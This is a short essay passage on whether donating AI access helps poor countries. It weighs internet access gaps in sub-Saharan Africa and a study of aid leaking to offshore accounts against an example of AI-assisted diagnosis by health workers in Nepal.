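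Even aid that isn't stolen may go mostly to people who are already well off. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study there found that 47 percent of city residents had internet access, compared with 12 percent of rural residents, so free access to a model would mainly help urban professionals. Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers estimated in "Elite Capture of Foreign Aid" (2022) that about 7.5 percent of World Bank aid to 22 highly aid-dependent countries leaked into offshore accounts.

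A loss of 7.5 percent justifies audits but hardly justifies withholding the rest. Donors could also send cash directly to poor households, which might value it more than any AI service. People can benefit from AI without owning a computer. In remote parts of Nepal, the health organization Possible trained community health workers to use AI-assisted diagnosis and set up telehealth centers with donated equipment, according to the United Nations.
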